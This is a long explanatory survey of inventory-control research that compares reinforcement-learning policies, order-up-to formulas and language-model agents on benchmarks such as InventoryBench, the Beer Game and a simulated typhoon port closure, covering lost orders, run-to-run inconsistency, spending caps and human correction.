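Memory might help a policy notice that a delivery is not getting any closer. Haines and Baisa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, tested networks with and without memory when average demand switched between 5 and 25 units a day without warning. With a lead time of ten days, the network with memory scored 329, the one without memory scored 151, and a tuned fixed rule scored −201. However, both levels of demand had appeared in training, and every delivery arrived on time.

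*Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (Li, Cheng and Han, 2026) includes supply disruptions, and some policies trained with standard methods incurred extreme costs. But the training included disruptions, and each policy received data on whether the supplier was currently available, which a buyer often does not know.

Another approach is to stop treating the lead time as fixed. In *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024) trained one policy on a wide range of demand patterns and lead times. The policy estimates the current values from recent data without retraining. This should help when deliveries gradually slow down, but the test cases came from the same range as the training cases. If the estimate counts only completed deliveries, a shipment that never arrives won't affect it.

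None of these studies trains a policy on reliable deliveries and then tests it with a shipment that has disappeared but is still recorded as on its way. A replay simulator like Alibaba's could run that test with little effort. It would keep two sets of inventory records, delete a shipment from the accurate set, show the policy only the other set, and count the days until the policy's orders changed.

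## InventoryBench: lost orders, demand shifts and human correction

Language models have been given a version of the test that the neural networks missed, in which an order is lost but still recorded as outstanding. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built a large set of ordering problems, some with lost orders, and tested three language models on it. They then had 69 people play three similar games with help from a formula or a model.

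### The test instances

*InventoryBench* has 1,320 problem instances. In each, a planner manages a single product for 47 or 50 periods, starting with no stock and five past demand figures. Customers who find the product out of stock do not come back, but the planner still learns how many units they wanted, information that retailers did not have during the pandemic.

Six hundred instances use H&M's weekly sales of 200 fashion products in 2019. They include dates and a product description, which a language model can read but a formula does not use. The other 720 use invented demand in ten patterns. Demand is steady in one pattern. In others, average demand jumps or drops in period 16, drifts up or down, follows a cycle, or surges for ten periods and then falls back. The largest jump raises average demand from 100 units to 300.

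Depending on the supply setting, orders arrive immediately, after exactly four periods, or after a random delay of one to three periods. In the random setting, each order also has a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The planner sees a promised lead time of two periods and gets no notice when an order is lost.

*SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com, points out that all the invented-demand instances with random supply share one sequence of delays and losses, and all the real-demand ones share another. The 440 instances with lost orders therefore test only two sequences, in which 32% and 30% of orders are lost.

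The score, called the normalized reward, is

max(0, total profit / (profit per unit × total demand))

where total profit is the profit on units sold minus the cost of holding unsold stock. A planner that met all demand and never had anything left over would score 1. Delays and losses put that out of reach. Liu and colleagues calculate that even a planner with perfect foresight would average 0.87 overall, and their figures imply 0.69 where orders go missing. Any overall loss counts as zero, so the score treats a planner that breaks even the same as one that buys a ruinous amount of stock. Rare disasters of that sort dominated the average in Amazon's earthquake test, and they would hardly show up here.

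### Four ways to combine a formula and a language model

The simplest of the four pipelines is a formula with no language model. It is an order-up-to rule with a cap on each order:

target = (1 + L)m + z√(1 + L)s

order = min(max(target − inventory position, 0), m + 1.645s)

Here m and s are the average and standard deviation of all past demand, L is the promised lead time, and z is a safety factor that rises with the cost of running out relative to the cost of holding stock. If demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the lead time is four periods, and a lost sale costs four times as much as holding a unit for one period, then z is 0.84 and the target is 547. A planner with a total of 400 units on hand and in transit is 147 short of the target, but the cap limits its order to 141.

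In the other three pipelines, a language model does some or all of the work:

- The model alone chooses every order.
- The model sees the formula's recommendation and can follow or override it.
- The model estimates the lead time and future demand, and the formula turns these estimates into an order.

The model starts afresh each period. It sees the current figures, past demand and any short notes it left for itself earlier.

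InventoryBench's instructions warn the model that orders may never arrive, explain that the formula cannot detect lost orders or lasting changes in demand, and tell the model to check for overdue shipments. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can act on a warning, which is easier than suspecting a problem nobody has mentioned. By the improvisation test used for the earlier disruptions, writing off a lost order was beyond the formula but routine for the models, which had the information and had been told what to check.

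### Results by lead time

The table gives the scores for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The overall scores are from Baek and colleagues, and the rest are averages of more detailed scores that Liu and colleagues recomputed from the released results.

| Pipeline | Immediate delivery | Four-period lead time | Random delays and lost orders | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.751 | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
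| Model alone | 0.785 | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.494 |
| Model overrides formula | 0.796 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.538 |
| Formula fed by model | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.241 | 0.501 |

(Baek and colleagues' text gives 0.218 instead of 0.241, but only the higher figure fits their overall average.)

Letting the model override the formula gave the best overall score, but only because of the instances with lost orders. When every order arrives on schedule, using the model to forecast and the formula for the arithmetic works better.

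The formula does badly with lost orders because it keeps counting them as stock in transit. Better forecasts do little to help, so the formula also scores poorly when the model supplies its inputs.

Without the formula, models fail to track the supply line. With a four-period lead time, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.243 on its own, against 0.429 for the formula. Models also adjusted little to costs. Gemini without the formula had stock left over in 74% of periods when a lost sale cost the same as holding a unit for one period, and in 76% when it cost 19 times as much. The formula's share rose from 47% to 60%.

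Results depended heavily on the choice of model, as the other two show. With Grok, the pipelines ranked in the same overall order as with Gemini, scoring 0.514 when the model could override the formula, 0.493 when it fed the formula and 0.459 when it worked alone. But with lost orders, Grok did slightly better alone (0.356) than with the formula's recommendation (0.333), perhaps because the recommendation was so often wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 overall in all three pipelines. Its best result with lost orders was 0.177, barely above the formula's 0.154, although it received the same warning as the other models.

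### Real shifts and imagined ones

In one of Baek and colleagues' examples, a model handles lost orders well. In period 10, the formula gave an order of zero for an H&M strap top because it counted 936 units as in transit. Gemini identified the orders from periods 1, 3 and 4 as long overdue, treated them as lost, estimated that only 390 units were in transit and ordered 210 more.

Gemini could also detect a real change in demand. In one instance, average demand doubled from 100 to 200 in period 16, and customers asked for 273 units. The model first considered that this could be either a fluke or a lasting change. After demand was high again, at 170 units, it concluded that demand had shifted and planned for about 220. By then the formula's estimate had barely moved, because the formula averages all past demand with equal weight.

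The same tendency to see patterns does harm when there are none. In one instance, where demand was steady and averaged 100, it reached 145 in a single period. Chance alone should produce demand that high about twice in 50 periods. Gemini treated this as a shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Actual demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Gemini still kept the idea of a shift, later describing the falling numbers as a "cooling" of the earlier spike.

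Across the instances with reliable deliveries, Gemini's forecasts helped most when demand moved in one direction and did not return. Feeding them to the formula raised its score from 0.626 to 0.791 for upward trends and from 0.557 to 0.656 for sudden drops. When demand was steady, the forecasts lowered the formula's score from 0.802 to 0.780, and the model alone scored only 0.653. For temporary surges and dips, the pattern closest to panic buying, the formula's score rose only slightly with the forecasts, from 0.651 to 0.668.

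For the H&M products, the models could also use general knowledge, such as that swimwear sells in spring and not in November, while the formula used only the sales figures.

None of this shows how the models would handle a change in demand unlike any they had read about. Inventory textbooks routinely cover trends, jumps and seasons, and the models were instructed to look for them.

### The classroom experiment

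Each participant in the classroom experiment was to play three games, one each for a swimsuit, a blazer and a pair of trousers. Swimsuit orders arrived at once and blazer orders after one period. On average, a quarter of trouser orders never arrived. Each game used a different one of three modes, matched to the products at random. In the first mode, the person saw the formula's recommendation and placed the order. In the second, the person also saw the language model's recommendation and its reasoning. In the third, the model placed the orders and the person could send it written guidance every four periods. Some people ran out of time, which left 187 completed games.

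| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the model | 0.534 |

Baek and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and tested four differences, all of which were statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between players and games, people did about 0.07 better with the model's advice than with the formula's alone. Reviewing each order beat periodic guidance by about the same amount. Adding a person also improved on the formula (p = 0.0098) and on the model (p = 0.000009).

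One model scored 0.464 with human guidance, lower than the 0.482 it scored with no person involved. The paper reports no test of this difference, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so it may be due to chance. The results give no sign that guidance helped, though they do not show that it made the model worse.

### What people corrected

People who reviewed each order mostly made the same kinds of corrections to the model's recommendations that the model had made to the formula's. They departed from the model's recommendations most after sudden changes in demand. They ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. In the later part of the trouser game, they consistently ordered more than the model recommended, because it sometimes failed to detect the lost orders and followed the formula instead.

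So the model that wrote off lost strap tops in one instance could miss lost trousers in another, which is also a silent failure. But the people reviewing the model's orders had an advantage because they were looking at one product and could see on a chart that stock was low despite the goods supposedly in transit.

Players who could only give guidance also noticed the missing trousers. One told the model to "ignore the in-transit inventory", and another asked for "way more generous orders". But a player who spotted a problem just after a pause had to wait for the next one, and the model then had to turn guidance such as "more generous" into a number. Players who reviewed each order could enter the number themselves.

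The experiment cannot separate these two causes, because the modes differ in both the timing and the form of human input. Having people send written guidance every period, or set the quantity themselves every fourth period, would show which one mattered. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model or a better way of passing on instructions could narrow the gap, or even reverse it.

A person who reviews every order has to step in four times as often as one who gives guidance every four periods, and a supermarket with 20,000 products could not review every order. If the frequency of review matters most, a firm has to choose which products to review daily. If the form of the input matters most, the firm could keep reviews infrequent and let people set quantities or correct the stock records directly, so that when they write off a lost shipment, the change takes effect at once and lasts.

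### Whether people and AI improve on each other

People working with AI can have a higher average score than either the AI or people alone, even if no individual beats both the AI and their own unaided score. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the people score 40 on their own, and the other half score 60. If the weaker half copies the AI and the stronger half ignores it, the people's average rises from 50 to 55, but the weaker half only matches the AI and the stronger half scores the same as it did unaided.

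Baek and colleagues therefore define a gain for each individual:

gain = score with AI − max(score without AI, AI's own score)

"Without AI" means with the formula but no language model. On average, people with the model's advice beat the better of the two alternatives by 0.050, or about 10%. Individual gains are harder to measure because nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so the study compares two groups. For each person who played without the model, it takes the better of their score and the AI's. If 80% of these figures are at or below some value, but only 30% of the scores with the model are, then at least 50% of people must have gained. The largest such difference at any value is the minimum share of people who benefited.

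By this method, at least 60% of players benefited in the swimsuit game, 30% in the blazer game and 36% in the trouser game. The last two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each group had only about 20 people, and the largest difference between two groups that small will usually be above zero even if nobody gained. The average individual gain was clearly positive only for the swimsuit, and for the blazer it was slightly negative (−0.012). If 30% of blazer players did gain, others must have lost by interfering with a model that was already doing well.

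The sample limits what a firm can conclude from these results. The players were classroom volunteers with nothing to gain or lose from their orders, and each managed one product at a time in a game whose rules allowed for lost orders. A buyer who handles a thousand products and answers to a manager may override software for different reasons and with less success.

### Newer planners and newer models

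The study's language models and best scores are also out of date. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* accepts new entries, and in September 2026 Liu and colleagues reported 0.631 on the full set, up from the previous best of 0.538. Their planner, SabreAgent, does not use a language model while it is running. They used one beforehand to draw up a seasonal sales curve for each H&M product and to propose a type of ordering rule for unreliable supply. SabreAgent otherwise relies on statistical forecasts and simulation, and it still scores 0.618 without the model's contributions.

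Much of the improvement comes from calculating order sizes better. The usual formula orders enough to cover all the demand expected before the delivery arrives, including customers who will find the shelf empty and leave. SabreAgent simulates how stock will run down before the delivery and orders only for customers who will come after it. With a four-period lead time it scored 0.567, against 0.443 for the best earlier entry. The usual formula was therefore a weak baseline, and a language model's advantage over it is little evidence of an advantage over good conventional software.

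The comparison is less clear when orders go missing. Baek and colleagues write that lost orders stay in the in-transit total. Liu and colleagues describe records that leave them out, which makes a loss easy to detect. If 100 units are in transit, a planner orders 50 and 30 arrive, the next total will be 120 if the new order survived and 70 if it was lost. Liu and colleagues prove that this check would reveal nothing if lost orders stayed in the total. If the two studies did use different records, SabreAgent had a much easier task than the language models did. (Its designers also made two choices after seeing some results from the test instances, which may have raised its score a little.)

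There is some evidence that a language model is still useful when supply is unreliable. Liu and colleagues let DeepSeek-V4-Flash adjust SabreAgent's orders within limits on 124 instances. These adjustments raised the score slightly for H&M products with lost orders and lowered it for those with a fixed four-period lead time. The other changes in score were too small to distinguish from chance.

More capable models reliably notice problems but still have trouble deciding what to order. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four newer models ran a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks in 50 scenarios. They had to infer events such as port congestion or a failing supplier from noisy weekly reports. All four named 84–88% of these problems, usually within a week. Yet two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, had higher total costs than a simple order-up-to rule that ignored the reports.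 GPT-5.4 did best, closing 62% of the gap between that rule and a strong statistical planner that saw the same reports but also knew the exact odds of each event.

One of Claude Sonnet 5's mistakes closely resembled the formula's. It had already been out of stock for two weeks and correctly reported that the port was congested. But it counted the 104 units in transit as enough to cover demand, even though many were stuck behind the congestion, and ordered nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It paid for air freight, locked in shipping rates and ordered far more than it needed, and the costs lasted longer than the closure.

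Newer models also fell short in two longer simulations from 2026. In *AutoVend* (2026), four of five language-model agents running 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days did worse than a rule-based ordering system. In *MerchantBench*, which simulates a year of running an online store, the best of eight models finished with 27.3% of human players' average net assets. Running a store involves much more than ordering stock, so the second result is weaker evidence about planning in particular.

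## Language-model agents in the Beer Game: different decisions from identical situations

InventoryBench tests one planner at a time and reports average scores. In a real supply network, each firm's orders are its supplier's demand, so one planner's mistake can spread to the others. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can place different orders in the same situation. The Beer Game, a classroom simulation, shows what happens when several such planners depend on one another.

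### Four firms and a three-week delay

Jay Forrester of MIT developed the Beer Game in the 1950s. Each player runs one firm in a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player ships as much of the customer's order as stock allows, then decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain. The factory instead decides how much to brew. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the shipment takes two more to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

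Each firm pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1.00 a week for every case it owes its customer. The team tries to minimize the four firms' total cost.

Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that, and nothing else changes. Prices are fixed, the factory has unlimited capacity, and placing an order is free, so the game leaves out three of the four causes of the bullwhip effect.

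Players still do very badly. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; final version 1989) analyzed 11 games with 44 players, including students and executives. On average, teams spent ten times as much as they would have by following a simple ordering rule. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than 8.

To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

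order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × supply line)

Here stock is cases on hand minus cases owed, a is the share of any shortfall the player tries to make up each week, and b is the share of the supply line the player takes into account. The best value of b is 1, and the players' average was 0.34. One factory player had an a of 0.65 and a b of 0. Because new beer took three weeks to arrive, this player ordered about two-thirds of the missing cases three weeks in a row before any of them came. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first dinner arrives. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases.

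Better information does not eliminate the habit. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) reports that in many later experiments people ignored the supply line even when it was prominently displayed. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that orders still swung when every player knew the distribution of customer demand. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites research that found the same weakness in language models.

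Sterman also replaced the players with the rules fitted to their own decisions, which cut costs by about 5%. The rules made the same mistakes as the people, but consistently from week to week. Inconsistency therefore added much less to the human players' costs than their bad rules did.

### Average costs against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents. Each agent's instructions list its stock, its backlog, the order it has just received, its last order and its last delivery, and the agent replies with a number.

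The best setup used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, shared current customer demand with every agent, and capped each agent's spending. Its average cost in a 20-week game was 652, 80% lower than the 3,207 for student teams at Georgia Tech. The paper's text calls the model Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed results for the 20-week game list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it is unclear which model produced this result. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by the same team, reported a cost reduction of at most 67%, using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

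The student average is a weak benchmark because a few disastrous games raise it. Even after the researchers excluded a twelfth team with a cost of 208,920, the other 11 teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with no extra help, averaged 2,142, which is a third below the student average but higher than the costs of seven of the 11 teams. The best Qwen setup beat all 11 teams.

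Telling agents what customers were buying lowered every model's costs, by 7% to 38%. Giving them figures for the supply line helped little and often made the swings worse. This is surprising because Long and colleagues list neglect of the supply line among the agents' systematic errors. Like Sterman's players, the agents seem to have needed a better way to use the supply-line figures more than the figures themselves.

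### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, using the same demand, instructions and starting stock each time. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Model, with no extra help | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
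| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 2.2 times its average, although its 30 runs differed only in the model's choices. The paper's text gives a range of 26% to 45% for the coefficients of variation, but its table goes up to 52% for Llama. Dividing Llama's standard deviation by its average confirms the 52%.

Student teams varied even more, with a coefficient of variation that works out at about 93% for the 11 teams in the 20-week game. But those teams were different people, and a firm can identify its good planners and keep them. The 30 runs all came from one model, and a firm can't tell in advance which runs will be good.

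### The agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call this problem the agent bullwhip. They take one firm's order in one week and measure how much it varies across the 30 runs. The agent bullwhip occurs when

variance across runs of a firm's order / variance across runs of its customer's order > 1

in the same week, or when the variance at a single firm grows from one week to the next.

The classical bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary from week to week within a single run. If a factory orders 6 cases every week in one run and 10 every week in another, its orders don't vary within either run, but nobody could have predicted which level it would choose.

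With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Differences at each firm also widened as the game went on. An agent that happens to order 5 extra cases in week 6 has a different supply line in week 7 and different stock in week 9, and it bases its later orders on those figures. The agents' orders did not become more consistent with experience, even though the agents received feedback on their costs.

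A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the agents' inconsistency from the effect of demand:

variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance of orders within each demand pattern

The first part comes from demand and the second from the agent. Suppose that normal demand and a surge are equally likely, and that in each case the agent is equally likely to place either of two orders.

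| Demand | Possible orders | Average order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 or 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Surge | 10 or 22 | 16 | 36 |

The averages, 8 and 16, have a variance of 16, which is the part caused by demand. The part caused by the agent is the average of the two variances, 4 and 36, which is 20. The total variance is 36, so in this example more than half of it would remain even if the firm could forecast demand perfectly.

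Demand was identical in all 30 runs, so all the differences between runs came from the agents. Long and colleagues also ran a version with no demand shock, in which customers bought 4 cases every week. Orders still varied widely between runs, again mostly at the upstream firms and in the later weeks.

A simplified mathematical model shows how small errors build up. Each firm forecasts by exponential smoothing with weight α, and orders enough to bring its inventory position to c weeks of forecast demand, plus or minus a random error. If the error is +5 cases, the firm orders 5 too many this week and 5 fewer next week, because its inventory position is then 5 too high. Each error therefore disturbs two orders, and adds twice its own variance. Each firm further up multiplies the variance it receives by at least

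g = 1 + 2cα + 2c²α² / (2 − α)

By the fourth firm, the variance of demand has grown by a factor of at least g⁴, and the planners' errors have added at least 2(1 + g + g² + g³) times the variance of one error. With c = 4 and α = 0.2, g is about 3.3 and the two multiples are about 120 and 103. With a steadier forecast (α = 0.05), they fall to about 4.3 and 15. Smoothing the forecast, a common remedy for the classical bullwhip, is much less effective at reducing the variance added by the planners' own errors.

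The model allows negative orders and assumes errors are independent from week to week. Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow its formula, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how large its effect would be.

### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with either 10 or 100 answers per order. The orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

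The paper's explanation is that the model has no stable ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects the supply line, and a hundred answers can repeat the same faulty reasoning. This explains why voting did not improve the orders, but not fully why they still differed between runs, since a model that always made the same mistake would order consistently.

Close votes could explain the rest. Suppose the model answers 8 cases 55% of the time and 12 cases 45% of the time. Even in a vote of 100 answers, 12 would win about 15% of the time. A 25-week game has 100 decisions, four a week, and one different result changes the stock figures in every later question, so later votes in the two runs are about different situations. Voting can reduce the random error in each decision, but the supply chain amplifies the error that remains.

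### A cap on spending

A firm can limit an agent's actions instead of changing how it reasons. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget for the whole game, equal to twice total customer demand, and blocked any order the agent could not pay for. This guardrail works on models that a firm cannot retrain, such as OpenAI's.

In the 20-week game, the cap lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen. Llama's costs still varied widely between runs, with the coefficient of variation falling only from 46% to 37%. The cap helped Qwen-3 4B more in the 25-week game, where it lowered the average cost by 22%, the cost of the worst run by 45%, and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%.

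### Training on the cost of past decisions

The other remedy was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. The training software plays a group of Beer Games with the current version of the model, then scores each decision against the others in the group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The reward for each order is the negative of the cost that followed it. The software compares each order only with the orders that the same firm placed in the same week of the other games. It then adjusts the model to make the better orders more likely and the worse ones less likely.

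The table compares the results for Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks. The costs with the cap follow from the percentages above.

| Setup | Average cost | Worst run | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with the cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Trained | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Training lowered the average cost far more than the cap did, but the cap made the results just as consistent with almost no effort. Adding the cap to the trained model improved the results only slightly.

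Long and colleagues got the results above, their best, by scoring each order on the later costs of the firm that placed it. They present this as training on the cost of the whole supply chain, but that was a different version, which they also tried and which worked less well. The four firms shared a single model, which learned from the decisions of all four. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm, also on that firm's own costs, the agents did worse than with no training.

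The contrast therefore shows the value of learning from every position in the chain. The paper interprets it as showing that firms must pool their cost data, but that doesn't follow. As with Alibaba's single network, though, a flaw in a shared model would affect all four firms at once.

The trained agents never faced a supply disruption, such as a lost shipment, a closed supplier or a changed lead time, in training or in the test. In training, demand varied at random around an average that stayed fixed for the whole game and lay between 5 and 20 cases a week. The test used only the standard pattern, in which demand starts at 4 cases a week and jumps to 8. The jump was new to the agents, but 8 cases a week was well within the range they had trained on. The result is good evidence that training makes a model steadier in a familiar kind of game, but the test didn't measure how the model would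 behave in a disruption.

The team's earlier article goes further, calling language models' ability to adapt a "strategic imperative" at a time of "black-swan events" and geopolitical shocks. No experiment in either publication includes such an event.

### When a cap blocks the right order

A spending cap limits the size of orders, whatever the reason for them. This works as long as large orders are nearly always mistakes, which is true in the Beer Game but not in a disruption.

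Even an ordinary rise in demand calls for orders that look excessive. A firm's stock falls while it waits for the first larger delivery, so to refill its shelves and supply line it has to order more than its customers are buying. Sterman simulated a manufacturer that counted its supply line in full and whose output never oscillated. When its customers' orders rose by 20%, the production it started each week still peaked more than 42% above the old level, so a cap set at 30% above normal would have blocked the correct response.

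The cap in the experiment was generous because the researchers knew in advance how much customers would buy. Customers buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, and each firm could order twice that, 368, if a case uses up one unit of budget. A manager in week 4, who had only seen sales of 4 a week, would have expected total demand of 100 and, by the same rule, set the cap at 200.

After the jump, each firm needs 12 more cases in its supply line, 4 for each of the three weeks of lead time. If every firm also restores its original stock, the retailer has to order 184 + 12 = 196 cases during the game, the wholesaler 208, the distributor 220 and the factory 232. Even without panic ordering, a cap of 200 would stop three of the four firms from ordering before the game ended.

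Emergencies require orders even further from normal. The shop that lost 12 units in a truck fire should order 16 units the next evening instead of its usual 4. A limit of 8 units a day would spread the replacement over three days, and customers would find the shelf empty in the meantime. Nokia's rush for chips after the Philips fire was justified, but it would have looked just like panic buying to anyone who saw only the orders.

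Another weakness of a budget for a whole period is that an agent that overreacts early spends money it may need later for a real emergency. A limit on each order doesn't have this problem. Neither kind of cap prevents an agent from ordering too little, as the shop's rule did after the truck fire.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that too tight a cap could prevent an agent from responding to a real shock, but they report results for only one cap and one demand pattern. Their advice that firms don't need both training and a cap is based on the same game, which had no disruption. In a disruption, the trained model would face conditions it wasn't trained on, and the cap might be the only protection left or the main obstacle to an effective response.

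### Judging an erratic agent in a disruption

A firm can simulate a port closure once to learn what an order-up-to rule would do, but a single simulation with an inconsistent agent shows only one of many possible responses.

The number of runs needed to detect a change in an agent's average cost rises with the square of the coefficient of variation. Suppose a disruption raises the average cost by 20%, and costs vary as much with the disruption as without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 80 runs with the disruption and 80 without for GPT-5 mini, but fewer than ten of each for the trained Qwen model.

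Rare failures are even harder to find. If an agent makes a ruinous series of orders in one game out of 50, there is a 55% chance that this won't happen in any of 30 test games.

GPT-5 mini dates from the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it, but newer small models also make different decisions in identical situations. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) repeated identical games with GPT-6 Luna and found that one measure of order swings varied by a factor of up to 17, enough to overturn conclusions about the effect of a supplier fire.

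A real disruption happens only once, so a firm cannot rerun it to check what caused the outcome. If a firm's costs double after a port closes, its managers will probably blame the port, but GPT-5 mini's costs more than doubled in one run with no closure. Sterman's players similarly blamed customer demand for problems they had caused themselves. When he asked them afterwards to sketch that demand, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some did not believe him when he showed them that it had been flat since week 5. An agent that comes through one crisis well may also just have been lucky.

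Inconsistency also makes unusual orders less useful as a warning. If a steady planner suddenly orders four times its normal amount, a manager has good reason to investigate. If an agent does this every few weeks for no reason, its managers learn to ignore large orders, including the one that responds to real news.

A consistent agent is easier to test, but it can be consistently wrong, like the rule that kept counting the burned goods. Because the trained Qwen model's results vary little, a few runs with a lost shipment or a closed factory would show fairly reliably how it responds, but Long and colleagues' paper includes no such runs.

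## Language-model agents facing a typhoon warning

Long and colleagues tested their agents in a Beer Game without disruptions. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), Joo, Cheon and Lee added a port that might close and warned the agents six days ahead. The warning raised average costs in every supply chain run by language models, even though a warning that arrives in words and leaves some time to act ought to suit them.

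### The port and the storm

The chain has four firms: an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. Everything the importer buys comes through one port. Daily consumer demand is a whole number from 0 to 8, each equally likely, so it averages 4. A unit in stock costs 0.5 a day and a unit owed to a customer costs 1.0. Each simulation lasts 40 days.

The storm is invented, but Joo and colleagues based it on records of ship arrivals at 136 ports during 240 typhoons and similar storms from 2019 to 2025. When a storm came within 400 km of a port, traffic fell sharply 46% of the time, which they rounded up to a 50% chance of closure. The three-day closure they chose is on the long side, since the median disruption eliminated the equivalent of 1.8 days of normal traffic, but container terminals in Shanghai and Ningbo closed for about three days during Typhoon Dolphin in August 2026.

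| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | First warning: a 50% chance that the port will close for about three days |
| 12 | Last day on which the importer can order goods that will arrive before a closure |
| 15 | Update: 70% if the storm is heading for the port, 30% if it is turning away |
| 16 | The port authority announces whether the port will close |
| 17–19 | If the port closes, no cargo passes through |
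| 20 | The port reopens |
| About 31 | The port finishes clearing the delayed cargo |

The importer's orders take two days to reach the factory, and the goods take two more days to arrive. Goods ordered on day 12 arrive on day 16, just before the port closes, while goods ordered on day 13 would arrive on day 17 and have to wait outside. The importer therefore has only days 11 and 12 to build up stock. The update on day 15 comes too late to help with this, but it can help firms decide whether to stop ordering extra.

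The stated probabilities are accurate. Out of 100 storms, 50 close the port, and the update is right 70% of the time. It points toward the port before 35 of the closures and 15 of the 50 misses, so 35 of the 50 storms with that update, or 70%, close the port.

The shortage lasts longer than the port closure. A backlog of about 12 units builds up in three days, and the reopened port can release at most 5 units a day. New arrivals take up 4 of those, so the backlog shrinks by one unit a day and takes 12 days to clear. Real ports also recover slowly. Kuehne+Nagel's *Typhoon Dolphin in China leaves more than 2.4m TEU stranded* reported on August 12 that ships were waiting an average of almost four days at Shanghai and more than two at Ningbo. Congestion had spread to southern China and was likely to take several weeks to clear.

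### How much extra stock the warning justifies

To judge the agents, Joo and colleagues needed a sensible response for comparison. They started with an order-up-to rule at each firm, with the targets that were cheapest in normal weather. A three-day closure holds up 3 × 4 = 12 units of the importer's supply. While a warning is in force, the importer raises its target by the expected shortage:

buffer = probability × days shut × daily demand = 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units

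An update to 70% raises the buffer to 8.4 units, and an update to 30% lowers it to 3.6.

They tried different multiples of this buffer on 1,000 random sequences of consumer demand, or demand paths, and calculated what the warning was worth each time:

value of the warning = expected cost without it − expected cost with it

Each expected cost is an average over storms that close the port and storms that miss it, weighted by their probabilities. Without a warning, the firms learn of a closure only on day 16.

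The warning was worth the most, 6.3, when the importer alone held a buffer of half the expected shortage. With the full buffer, its value was close to zero (−0.9), and with four times the full buffer, it was −110.9. The chain lost 57.7 on average because of the typhoon, so even the best of these responses recovered only about a ninth of the damage.

Even in storms where the update pointed toward the port and the port then closed, the full buffer produced a smaller net saving than half the buffer did (12.5 versus 16.5). The full buffer cut backlog costs at the retailer, wholesaler and importer by 41.9, but it added 16.0 in holding costs at those three firms and 13.4 in costs at the factory.

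The factory limited how much the buffer could help. It has a safety stock of only 2 units, and making more takes three days. If the importer orders extra on day 11, the factory receives the order on day 13. Any units it has to make are ready on day 16 and reach the port on day 18, when the port is shut. If the port stayed open after the same update, the full buffer was surplus and raised costs by 18.0. The formula for the expected shortage leaves out what stock costs and whether it can arrive in time, so it is useful for estimating the size of the shortage but a poor guide to the cheapest response.

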